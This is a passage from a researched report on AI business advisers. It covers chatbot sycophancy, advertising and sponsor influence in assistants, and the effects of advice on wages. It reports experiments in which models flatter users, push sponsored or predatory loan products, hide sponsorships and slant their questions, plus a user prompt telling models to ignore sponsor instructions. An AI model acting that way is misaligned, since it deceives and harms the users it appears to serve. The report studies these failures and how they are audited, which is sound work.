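Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The accuracy result matters more for business, because convergence helps only if people move towards a better choice. The more flattering chatbot removed nearly all of the convergence, though it didn't push people further apart than having no advice did.

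The two teams may disagree less than it seems, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. In the live conversations, they told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). That experiment had no group without AI. Suppose people would rate themselves 4 out of 7 with no advice, 4.5 after approval and 3.5 after disapproval. The experiment would show a one-point difference, but flattery would have caused only half of it. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI, so they could measure the effect of an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot.

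The studies also covered different subjects. A chatbot can supply a missing fact or a neglected argument about an investment, and convergence was greater when it gave more facts and more opposing arguments. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and the user has a personal reason to want a particular verdict. Business decisions can resemble either. The bakery owner's question about how many loaves to bake for a holiday is like Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, but asking whether her staff keep leaving because of how she treats them is much more like a quarrel.

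The findings on what users like are also compatible, since people can prefer approval to outright disapproval without wanting extra flattery.

### Little direct evidence from business

Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks come close to business decisions. Participants forecast a made-up company's earnings, chose how much to produce before knowing demand, and divided money between a savings account and an investment fund. The chatbot's effect did not detectably differ between financial tasks and the rest. The only hint of people moving apart came when they stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance.

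These were brief decisions, usually with a few dollars at stake, and none concerned a plan the participant had spent months on. No published experiment appears to have varied how much an AI flattered owners while they decided on their own business plans, prices or investments.

### Asking about the same plan in two ways

The bakery owner expects her second shop to sell $300,000 of bread and cakes a year. After paying for ingredients and other costs that rise with sales, she would keep 40%, or $120,000. Rent and staff would cost $100,000, leaving a profit of $20,000.

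| What she asks | What the wording invites |
|---|---|
| "My shop is always full. Should I expand?" | Reasons to go ahead, and advice on sites and loans. A full shop passes as proof that a second one would fill up too. |
| "What would make this fail?" | A search for weak points, such as a high rent, the lack of a good manager, or regular customers who simply switch shops. |

The last weak point could be enough to make the new shop lose money. If a quarter of its sales came from customers of the old shop, the business would gain only $225,000 in sales. She would keep $90,000 of that, which is $10,000 less than the new shop's yearly rent and staff costs. An adviser could have raised this in reply to the first question, but that question gives it less reason to.

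The second question is also slanted, since an adviser can think of ways for even an excellent plan to fail. She would do better to give the adviser the figures, ask it to compare opening the shop with staying as she is, and ask which figure would change the answer. Here that figure is the share of sales taken from the old shop, and she loses money if it is more than a sixth. The adviser can't know the share, but she can roughly estimate it by asking customers where they live.

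Research on wording supports this approach, though it measured the models' answers, not people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that mentioning a leaning in the opening message made the chatbot 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that models agree more with a belief when the user presents it as their own than as someone else's. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which is about relationship advice, cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give in more often when a user objects in conversation than when asked to evaluate competing answers. An owner might therefore do better to describe the plan as a stranger's and ask for an assessment.

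### Whether weak firms would suffer most

Managers of badly run firms tend to overrate their firms, so an adviser that agrees with its users would leave more mistakes uncorrected there than at well-run firms. Suppose a strong manager and a weak one each propose 50 changes in a year, and 10 of the strong manager's ideas are bad, compared with 25 of the weak manager's. A frank adviser that catches half the bad ideas would save the strong manager from five mistakes and the weak one from 12 or 13. An adviser that approves of everything would prevent none of these mistakes, so its flattery would hurt the weak manager more.

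Experience with AI may matter too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI less than once a week converged less after talking to the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that these people may not realise how much a chatbot favours their views, and so may not allow for it. Weaker firms tend to adopt AI later, which could leave their owners more vulnerable to this bias. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval also had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

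These findings make it plausible that flattery does extra harm to weak firms, but neither team measured how well anyone ran a business. A flattering adviser can still tell a poorly informed owner something new. If the ordinary chatbot's gains in accuracy carried over to business, owners of weak firms might be better off with it than with no advice.

### What remedies can do

Cheng and colleagues found that an AI's approval swayed people's judgment about as much when it was written in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them either, even though they trusted it less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that having a model reason for longer before answering made no consistent difference in the three models they checked.

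Developers can change a model's standing instructions quickly. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes what a hacker claimed were GPT-4o's instructions before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. The first version told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the second told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI says changing the instructions reduced much of the harm, but it still withdrew the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that efforts to reduce flattery may teach a model to avoid only the flattery that users would notice.

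Changes to training could be a more fundamental fix, but the tests so far are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another AI to grade its answers. The model's inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause problems, so the result shows that grading instructions can matter but not how much they usually do. They also suggest rebalancing the human ratings so that models see more cases where the user needs correcting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction to the reward and proves it is the best one under idealised assumptions.

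Asking for criticism is the easiest remedy for an owner to try. In Cheng and colleagues' research, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in their conflict after an AI disapproved of what they had done, compared with 50% after it approved. But the researchers had told the model in the live conversations to disapprove regardless of what the user had done. An adviser with similar instructions might talk the bakery owner out of a good second shop as readily as a bad one. A useful trial would give some owners an ordinary adviser and others one that looks for the main weakness in each plan, then count how many good and bad plans each group dropped.

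## Whether suppliers and sponsors bend the advice

Owners can partly protect themselves against flattery by asking an AI adviser for criticism. Protecting themselves against a sponsor's influence is harder, because they may not know the adviser has a sponsor. The incentive to slant the adviser's answers depends on who pays for them.

### Who earns what

| Source of income | Who pays | What would raise it |
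|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | The firm | Keeping the owner happy, with good advice or with flattery |
| Usage fees | The firm, or the operator of a product it uses | More and longer tasks |
| Advertising | Companies that want the firm's custom | Conversations that lead to purchases |
| Commissions | The seller of whatever the firm buys | Recommending sellers that pay, especially their dearer products |
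| The supplier's own software and services | The firm | Recommending more AI from the same supplier |

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists subscriptions, sales to large companies, usage fees and advertising as parts of its business. Commissions are more likely to tempt an operator, such as a travel site with a booking assistant. A 20% commission on a $6,000 software contract is $1,200, as much as an owner paying $20 a month for a subscription brings in over five years.

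### Advertising in the main assistants

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had used them by 21 October, in 89 countries, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI gives choosing software for a business as one example of a decision people use ChatGPT to make.

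OpenAI planned to put ads in separate blocks labelled "Sponsored", according to Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. OpenAI matches the ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another picks the ads. The second system also uses a language model, which selects candidate ads based on the conversation. Advertisers then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

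If this separation works as OpenAI describes, an owner who asks how to keep track of stock may get sound advice with an ad for stock-control software below it. But the ad may lead straight to a sales pitch. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which lets users who click an ad talk to an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI also linked its advertising system to HubSpot and Shopify, which both sell software to businesses. It now has commercial partners whose products owners may ask ChatGPT about, though that doesn't mean ChatGPT favours either company.

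Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. In October it announced it was extending them to ten more countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, and adding them to follow-up questions in the US. It promises to label the ads clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). An analysis described in *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) found that advertisers were rarely among the sources for the answers. This is mildly reassuring, because if advertising bought a place in the answers, advertisers should often appear among the sources. Google is also preparing to bring ads to its Gemini app, according to a December report (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

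### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that separation, when the model that writes the answer is also told to promote something. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's standing instructions asked the model to prioritise certain airlines but did not order it to. The user wanted a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

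Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. The rates for some of the best-known models were:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

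A booking site's assistant that promotes the site's partners behaves much like a shop assistant. The harm comes when customers think the assistant is working for them. All these models have newer versions, which may behave differently.

Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. If this carried over to business, AI advisors might steer struggling firms towards expensive products less often than they steer prosperous firms. The results for loans are more worrying. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71% of its answers to relevant questions.

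### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message:

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
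| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but it also told the model to choose by price. Most of the improvement came with that rule alone, so the table may have added little. Asking only for independence left a substantial bias.

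Owners may find this harder to copy than travellers would. Someone choosing payroll software rarely wants the cheapest program that works, so they would have to decide what matters and tell the adviser. The models in the experiment were also given both flights. A real adviser may omit a good supplier from its comparison, and the owner would not notice.

The exact rates depend on which AI model judges the answers. Three AI judges put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies from the ten downloadable models. But by all three judges' ratings, the request for a table reduced that share to 2% or less.

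Maier and colleagues also had users describe money troubles to an assistant told to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. A person who urgently needs cash is unlikely to ask for a comparison table. The ten downloadable models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that warned against the lenders, though probably under 2%.

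### What people choose and notice

These tests measured what models recommended, not what people bought. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

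| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

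The last column is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

Placing the sponsored books first in the chat had no clear effect on the share of people who chose them, compared with the search page. When the model was told to persuade, that share more than doubled. So keeping ads separate from answers matters much more than where an ad appears.

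The participants may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they should have been about as good as the others. People who had been persuaded were also about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. A sponsor with an inferior or overpriced product would do more harm, though people might also be harder to persuade.

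### Bias in the questions

An adviser can steer a choice without saying anything misleading about the products. Suppose an owner is choosing between two bookkeeping programs. The sponsor's program is easier to use, the rival's handles payroll better, and their phone support is equally good. The adviser asks whether ease of use matters more than phone support. The owner truthfully says yes, and the adviser recommends the sponsor's program without ever asking about payroll, which matters most to the firm.

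*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a sponsor could influence the advice AI models gave simulated shoppers. One model asked the shopper a single question, and a second model recommended a product without knowing which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. The change left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

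Merely telling the questioner that the platform would profit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, changed no choices. So Li's result shows that slanted questions can change choices, but not that models slant them on their own. Li also made up the numbers for the shoppers' preferences, and every product category followed the same simple pattern.

### Purchases that firms make

All these experiments concern consumers. A firm may have a bookkeeper who checks prices, but its purchases can be larger and harder to reverse than a flight or a book.

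The cost of biased advice also has to be weighed against its benefits. The small firm that could gain $3,250 a year from better management would lose $600 of that if its adviser steered it to software that costs $50 a month more than an equally good program, leaving it $2,650 ahead. But if the adviser sent it to a lender that charges 35% on a $20,000 loan when it could have borrowed at 15%, the extra $4,000 in interest would exceed the gain. Weak firms are probably more likely to be short of cash, so biased advice about loans could hurt them most.

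A small test by Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, covered business purchases, including office space and software for keeping customer records. A small OpenAI model answered the same buyer either as a general assistant or as a sales representative. In the five scenarios with complete results, the sales representative always proposed a next step, such as booking a demonstration, while the assistant did so twice. Each clearly picked the right product in three scenarios. Five scenarios are far too few to show whether the sales role made the advice worse.

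Sellers can also influence an AI adviser without paying its supplier. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models tend to favour established brands, but that a rival could beat one by using authoritative language in its product description, such as made-up clinical evidence. The effect was about the same as adding 0.17 points to a product's rating. Keeping ads out of the answers does not prevent this, because the model gets the claim from the seller's product description.

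### Assistants that don't try to sell

General assistants seem to be poor at selling when they have no instructions to promote anything. Tannenbaum searched 279 first replies from ChatGPT-type models to people who had asked for help choosing or buying something. About 23% contained a phrase recommending something, and none contained a sales phrase such as "add to cart" or "request a quote". Among 56 people who more clearly wanted to buy, 43% got a recommendation and none got a sales phrase.

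This was a search for certain phrases, so it can't show how often anyone bought anything. Tannenbaum's company also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it is affiliated with a sales agent that competes with general assistants. But the result is compatible with the book experiment, where models became persuasive once the researchers told them to persuade.

An assistant that doesn't push a sale is good for an owner seeking advice, but it gives merchants a reason to use specialised sales agents instead. An owner may then talk to both a neutral assistant and a seller's agent, and the two may sound much alike.

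### Human advisers on commission

Human advisers have similar conflicts of interest. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. The advisers tended to push actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. They often went along with clients' mistaken ideas about investing when those ideas benefited the advisers.

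*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports a similar study of life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that paid them high commissions, even when customers could have got the same cover and more savings by buying cheaper insurance and saving separately. They too went along with customers' mistaken beliefs.

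So human advisers are not a neutral standard for judging AI. An owner who asks a chatbot about insurance, rather than asking a broker paid on commission, may get less biased advice, even if the chatbot shows ads.

Human agents tend to recommend what pays them more, but the bias works differently in AI. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 what commission the booking site would earn, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model earns nothing itself, so its bias depends on how its developer trained it and what the operator tells it to do. An operator can add or remove a bias for every customer at once by changing one sentence in the model's instructions.

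### OpenAI trains public advisers

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Helping small businesses put AI to work* announced a partnership with the association representing America's Small Business Development Centers. According to Mchunu (2026), in *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors*, OpenAI will train about 150 of the centres' advisers, who will run workshops for at least 1,000 small businesses and follow up with the owners. Owners who complete the programme get free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot.

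The advisers learn OpenAI's curriculum and how to run a practical workshop. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) explains that running a workshop includes helping people use AI on their own tasks and judge the results. The advisers must pass an assessment before they lead a session.

This could do a lot of good, because an adviser sits with owners while they try something on their own work and can help them tell good suggestions from bad ones, which many owners in Kenya seemed to find hard. But there is little evidence yet on results. After OpenAI's earlier training events, 42% of respondents reported saving at least five hours a week. TechInformed points out that respondents estimated the savings themselves and that OpenAI's report doesn't establish that the events caused them.

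The conflict of interest exists even if no one takes a commission. An adviser who has learned one company's product will find that product easiest to recommend, and an owner who has set up her invoices and customer messages in ChatGPT has a reason to stay when the free period ends. The 1,000 owners matter little to OpenAI's revenue. If a fifth of them later subscribed at $20 a month, they would pay $48,000 a year in total. The advisers' other clients matter more, because if each of the 150 advisers sees 200 owners a year, OpenAI's training could influence advice to 30,000 firms a year, including some that would do better with a rival's product or a cheap spreadsheet.

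Other programmes raise the same problem. In November, OpenAI launched OpenWorks, which pays local experts up to $8,000 a month to help small firms free of charge. *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firms get three free months of ChatGPT Business. OpenAI's *OpenWorks* suggests an ad campaign as one possible project, and OpenAI sells ads. Google's charitable arm supports a similar training programme, through which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce hopes to reach 40,000 owners in three years.

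The centres could reduce the conflict of interest and keep most of the benefit by teaching each task with products from at least two suppliers and having advisers first ask whether the firm needs AI for the task.

### What could keep advice honest

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In the theory of biased advice, an owner who knows the size of the bias can allow for it. But in the book experiment, 55.5% of people who had a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who chose one without the warning or labels. Disclosure can also shift biased advice to other products. When India required agents to reveal their commission on one type of insurance, they recommended other products with high commissions that they didn't have to disclose.

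Owners can avoid advertisers' influence by paying for the adviser, but the supplier still gains from flattering them and selling them more AI. Those who can't or won't pay get a free version with ads, and weak firms may be more likely to be among them. Public advisers avoid these problems, but their time is expensive, and the OpenAI partnership shows how they can come to depend on training from a private supplier.

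A legal duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that AI advisers should have duties like those of a lawyer or doctor, but currently don't. Under such duties, a platform that took money from payday lenders would have to disclose this to anyone who asked it about small-business loans. If the conflict was serious enough, the platform would have to remove the conflict or decline to answer. Erickson accepts that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty and suggests that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

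Lange adds that the duty should fall on whoever controls the behaviour in question. A developer would be responsible for training a model to keep users talking, and an operator would presumably be responsible for telling the model to favour a sponsor. Lange also argues that a company that designs a product to look as if it acts for the user can't escape the duty through its terms of service. That would help to separate an adviser from a seller's agent, which can promote the seller's goods as long as it doesn't pose as the buyer's adviser. But these arguments concern what companies owe people, and they don't show that such a duty would improve advice. Courts would also have to distinguish disloyal recommendations from mistaken ones, which is hard if a product suits some firms and not others.

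Independent audits could supply some of that evidence. An auditor can ask the same question hundreds of times and see which products come up, which no single owner can do. *TourMart* (2026), for example, is a tool for auditing whether AI travel agents steer customers towards options that earn commissions. But audits are easy to get wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt to repeat the flight test, the AI judge used up its word limit before giving a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at just 4.7%. They fixed the problem, but an auditor who hadn't would have wrongly concluded that the models rarely recommended sponsored flights.

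Auditors also need to look at more than the final answer. In Li's experiment, an AI judge checked 20 recommendations that followed slanted questions and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said. But when it looked at the questions, it found that all 20 had left out an important trade-off. To tell a sponsor's influence from an honest recommendation, an auditor would ideally change the sponsor and see whether the advice changed too. Wu and colleagues could do this because they wrote the instructions themselves. With a commercial product, the auditor would need the company's cooperation or a law that required it.

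## Whether better-advised firms gain at their workers' expense

An AI adviser with no sponsor and no habit of flattery would still be working for the owner, who usually wants more profit. Suppose a firm adds 100 of value a year and pays 60 of it in wages, which leaves a profit of 40. Here are three ways the profit could rise:

| What changes | Value added | Wages | Profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
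| Nothing yet | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Output grows 10% and wages keep pace | 110 | 66 | 44 | 60% |
| Wages fall 6% and output stays the same | 100 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 56.4% |
| Output grows 10% and wages grow 1% | 110 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 55.1% |

Growth with a constant labour share brings the owner only 0.4 more than the pay cut, so an adviser told to raise profit would rate the two almost equally. The staff would be 9.6 better off with growth than with the pay cut, a difference of about a sixth of their original pay. If the growth plan cost 0.5 to carry out, the pay cut would be more profitable. The pay cut would also be much quicker than the months of work the Mumbai mills needed.

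The most profitable case for firms, in which output grows and wages hardly move, may also be the most common. Rent-sharing means paying workers part of the firm's profits, on top of what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, report that in most studies, a 10% rise in value added per worker raises wages by between 0.5% and 2%. Staff at a better-advised firm might therefore get a small rise while their share of the firm's income fell, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that anyone's pay was cut.

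Researchers have not yet measured how AI advice affects wages. The closest evidence comes from firms that hired consultants and firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree, and the two sets of results conflict.

### Belgian firms that hired consultants

Belgian firms must tell the tax authority each year how much they sold to each business customer. Bijnens and colleagues used these records to find every payment that Belgian firms made to ten large strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. They left out the four biggest accounting companies, because the records don't separate those companies' consulting from their audits.

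Most clients were already successful. The median client had about 90 employees, compared with fewer than three at the median non-client, and clients paid more than twice as much per worker. But the firms with the highest and lowest total factor productivity were both more likely to hire consultants than those in between. The median client spent about €328,000 in a year, or 1% of its payroll, and more than 70% of engagements ended within a year.

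To estimate the effects, the researchers picked out 296 firms whose spending on consultants had suddenly jumped, to an average of about €600,000. They compared these firms with others in the same broad sector that had never hired any of the ten consultancies. Because the two kinds of firm differ so much, the researchers gave each comparison firm a weight, chosen so that the weighted average had followed the same path as the clients over the previous four years. Any later divergence is their estimate of what consulting did:

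| Outcome, averaged over five years | Clients compared with similar firms |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 3.6% higher |
| Average wage | 2.7% higher |
| Labour share | No detectable change |
| Number of employees | 2.5% lower (could be due to chance) |
| Dismissals | Slightly higher |
| Work done by temporary agency staff | Lower |
| Profit margin | No clear change |

If consultants mainly helped owners take income from workers, wages and the labour share should have fallen. Nearly half of the academics in the same team's survey agreed with that view of consulting. As a group, the academics also predicted smaller wage gains and more dismissals than the records showed.

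The wage gain is surprisingly large, though. Three-quarters of the productivity gain seems to have gone into wages, when the usual estimate is closer to a tenth. This could be partly because the firms changed whom they employed. If a firm cuts 2.5% of its staff, and those workers earned half the average wage, the average rises by 1.3% without anyone getting a raise. So job losses alone could account for perhaps half of the 2.7% wage gain, and replacing low-paid staff with better-paid specialists could account for more. Executive pay probably isn't the reason, because Belgian firms usually pay their top managers through separate companies.

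The productivity estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 7%, and TFP showed no clear gain on average. Firms chose whether to hire consultants, so some may have done so because they were already about to expand. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether clients and comparison firms were diverging beforehand, but the weights were chosen to make their earlier paths match. The sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period, and average wages don't measure how dismissed workers fared afterwards.

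Firms with below-median productivity gained more output per worker than the rest, and their wages rose by about as much. This is another sign that help can narrow a productivity gap, here without lowering average pay. But all these firms could afford €600,000 of advice, so even the less productive ones were quite different from a struggling workshop.

### Chief executives with business degrees

Acemoglu and colleagues studied 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 Danish firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. They compared them with firms whose chief executives never had one, allowing for industry, region and size. Before the appointment, wages had moved in much the same way in both groups. Five years after it, they had not:

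| Compared with other firms after five years | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker | 6.2% lower | 2.6% lower |
| Earnings of staff who stayed | 8.4% lower | 2.7% lower |
| Labour share of value added | 5 points lower | 3.4 points lower |
| Output, employment and investment | No rise | No rise |
| Return on assets | 1.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |

These firms mostly raised pay more slowly than others rather than cutting it. If pay at the comparison firms had risen by 15% over the five years, a relative fall of 6.2% would mean that pay rose by about 8% at the American firms with new business-trained chief executives.

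This resembles the pay cut in the opening example, because profit rose without extra output. American shareholders received more in dividends and share buybacks. Chief executives with business degrees also earned 2.5% more than their peers in the United States and 9.7% more in Denmark. More workers left, especially the best paid, although lower-paid workers lost a larger share of their earnings.

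Firms may choose a business-trained chief executive because they already want to hold down costs, and Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, since the timing then had little to do with the firm's problems, and the results were similar. Those firms still chose the successor, so for American firms the researchers also used the make-up of the board at the time of a retirement. Boards with more outside directors who had business degrees were much more likely to appoint a chief executive with one, but wages at their firms had not grown any differently before the retirement. This method also showed lower wages and no rise in output.

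A board might still have wanted slower wage growth all along but had to wait for a vacancy. In that case, the appointment would be how the board achieved it.

The most informative test used changes in foreign demand. If Germans start buying more of a product that one Danish firm happens to sell there, for example, the firm's profits rise through no special effort by its chief executive. A 10% rise in value added per worker raised hourly wages by 1.7% under chief executives without a business degree, but didn't raise them under those with one. For a worker who earns €40,000 a year, the difference is €680. It came entirely from how the chief executives shared gains, since neither group cut wages when foreign demand fell.

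Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that business schools taught managers to put shareholders first and to treat staff as a cost. The effects were larger for Danish chief executives who got their degrees after 1980, when this teaching had become more common, and degrees in economics or engineering didn't have the same effect. The American firms' annual reports also used more shareholder-value language after the appointment. But the study can't distinguish the effect of what business schools teach from the effect of the kind of person who chooses to attend one.

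The American estimates are also weaker than others. The census data don't record value added for American firms, so the researchers converted a fall of 1.7 points in wages as a share of sales into the 5 points in the table. The American labour share had already been drifting down before the appointments, so they could not rule out that the true effect on it was zero. American firms that appointed these chief executives had also tended to pay more than others of their size and industry, so slower wage growth may have brought pay at some of them back towards normal.

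### Why the two studies can both be right

A firm's managers have to find ways to produce more and decide who gets the proceeds. Consultants in Belgium seem to have helped with production, then left the same managers to divide the gains as before. A new chief executive with a business degree changed how the firm divided its income but didn't raise production.

The countries also differ in how much freedom managers have to set pay. Collective agreements cover nearly all Belgian employees, and most wages there rise automatically with consumer prices, so consultants had little room to recommend lower pay. American managers have much more freedom. Denmark is in between, because most of its workers belong to unions but many agree their pay at the firm level, where managers have considerable influence. Wages fell most in the United States, less in Denmark and not at all in Belgium, which fits this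 explanation, but three countries and two kinds of event are too few to confirm it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that management consultants may have spread the same ideas as business schools, and Belgium may be one of the hardest places to detect this.

An AI adviser could have either effect. If an owner who has always shared the gains from good years with his staff asks how to reduce defects, the advice will probably raise output and he will probably keep sharing. But he could also ask what his staff would earn elsewhere, learn that he pays 8% more than he has to, and raise profit by cutting their pay, without raising output. He might also pick up a way of thinking from an adviser he consults every day, as managers may do at business school. Whether this happens depends partly on what the adviser brings up unprompted.

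The World Management Survey's scale of good management rewards a focus on shareholder value, an attitude that seems to have slowed wage growth in Denmark and the United States. If developers trained or tested an AI adviser on that scale, the adviser could raise a firm's score while teaching its owner the same attitude.

### Stable shifts at Gap

Shift scheduling seems to set owners against staff. Shops want staffing to match customer demand, so many use software that changes shifts from week to week. Workers then can't plan childcare, classes or a second job.

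Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that tested whether shops really need this. It ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. All 28 published their schedules two weeks ahead and stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The researchers randomly chose 19 stores to try five further changes:

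- shifts that started and ended at the same times on different days
- the same shifts for each worker from week to week
- a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- an app that let staff swap shifts without asking a manager
- extra staff at times when the data showed that a store was losing sales for lack of them

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed analysis, found that productivity rose by 5.1% in the treated stores, with sales up 3.3% and labour down 1.8%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. The earlier report put the rise in median sales at 7%, so the 3.3% figure is safer. Staff were late less often and turned more visitors into buyers. One manager explained that somebody who works every Tuesday knows which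 signs to put up on Tuesdays.

Staff in the treated stores found their schedules more predictable and were more likely to say that managers assigned hours fairly. But only the core part-timers got more hours, so most workers gained stability but no extra money.

If sales rise by 3.3% and labour falls by 1.8%, labour's share of sales falls by about 5%. Most workers seem to have preferred the new schedules, even though, judged by that number alone, the experiment took income from them. A study of AI advice that measured only wages would miss a change in schedules like this one, whether it helped or hurt workers.

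The extra staffing cost Gap about $31,200 across the 19 stores. At $15 an hour, that is around three hours a week for each store, too little to explain much of the rise in sales alone. In the earlier report, Williams and colleagues estimated that the whole package brought in $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks. Using the later, lower estimate of the effect on sales, the extra revenue would be roughly half that. Even if the stores kept only a third of it after paying for the clothes, they would have recovered the extra staffing cost many times over. The researchers warn that extending the changes to a whole company might also require replacing its scheduling software.

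The experiment covered only 28 stores from one willing company, and it can't show which of the five changes mattered. But it shows that an owner may be wrong about where the firm's interests conflict with its workers'. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly staff hours. Managers traced much of the rest to headquarters, which changed promotions at the last minute, gave wrong information about deliveries and sent executives on visits.

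If a store manager asks an AI adviser to match staff to customers hour by hour, the result will probably be a tighter schedule, but asking why schedules keep changing might reveal that the promotions calendar is the cause. To find the better answer, the adviser would need to consider sales, lateness and the loss of experienced staff, as well as the wage bill.

### Whose interests the developers' rules protect

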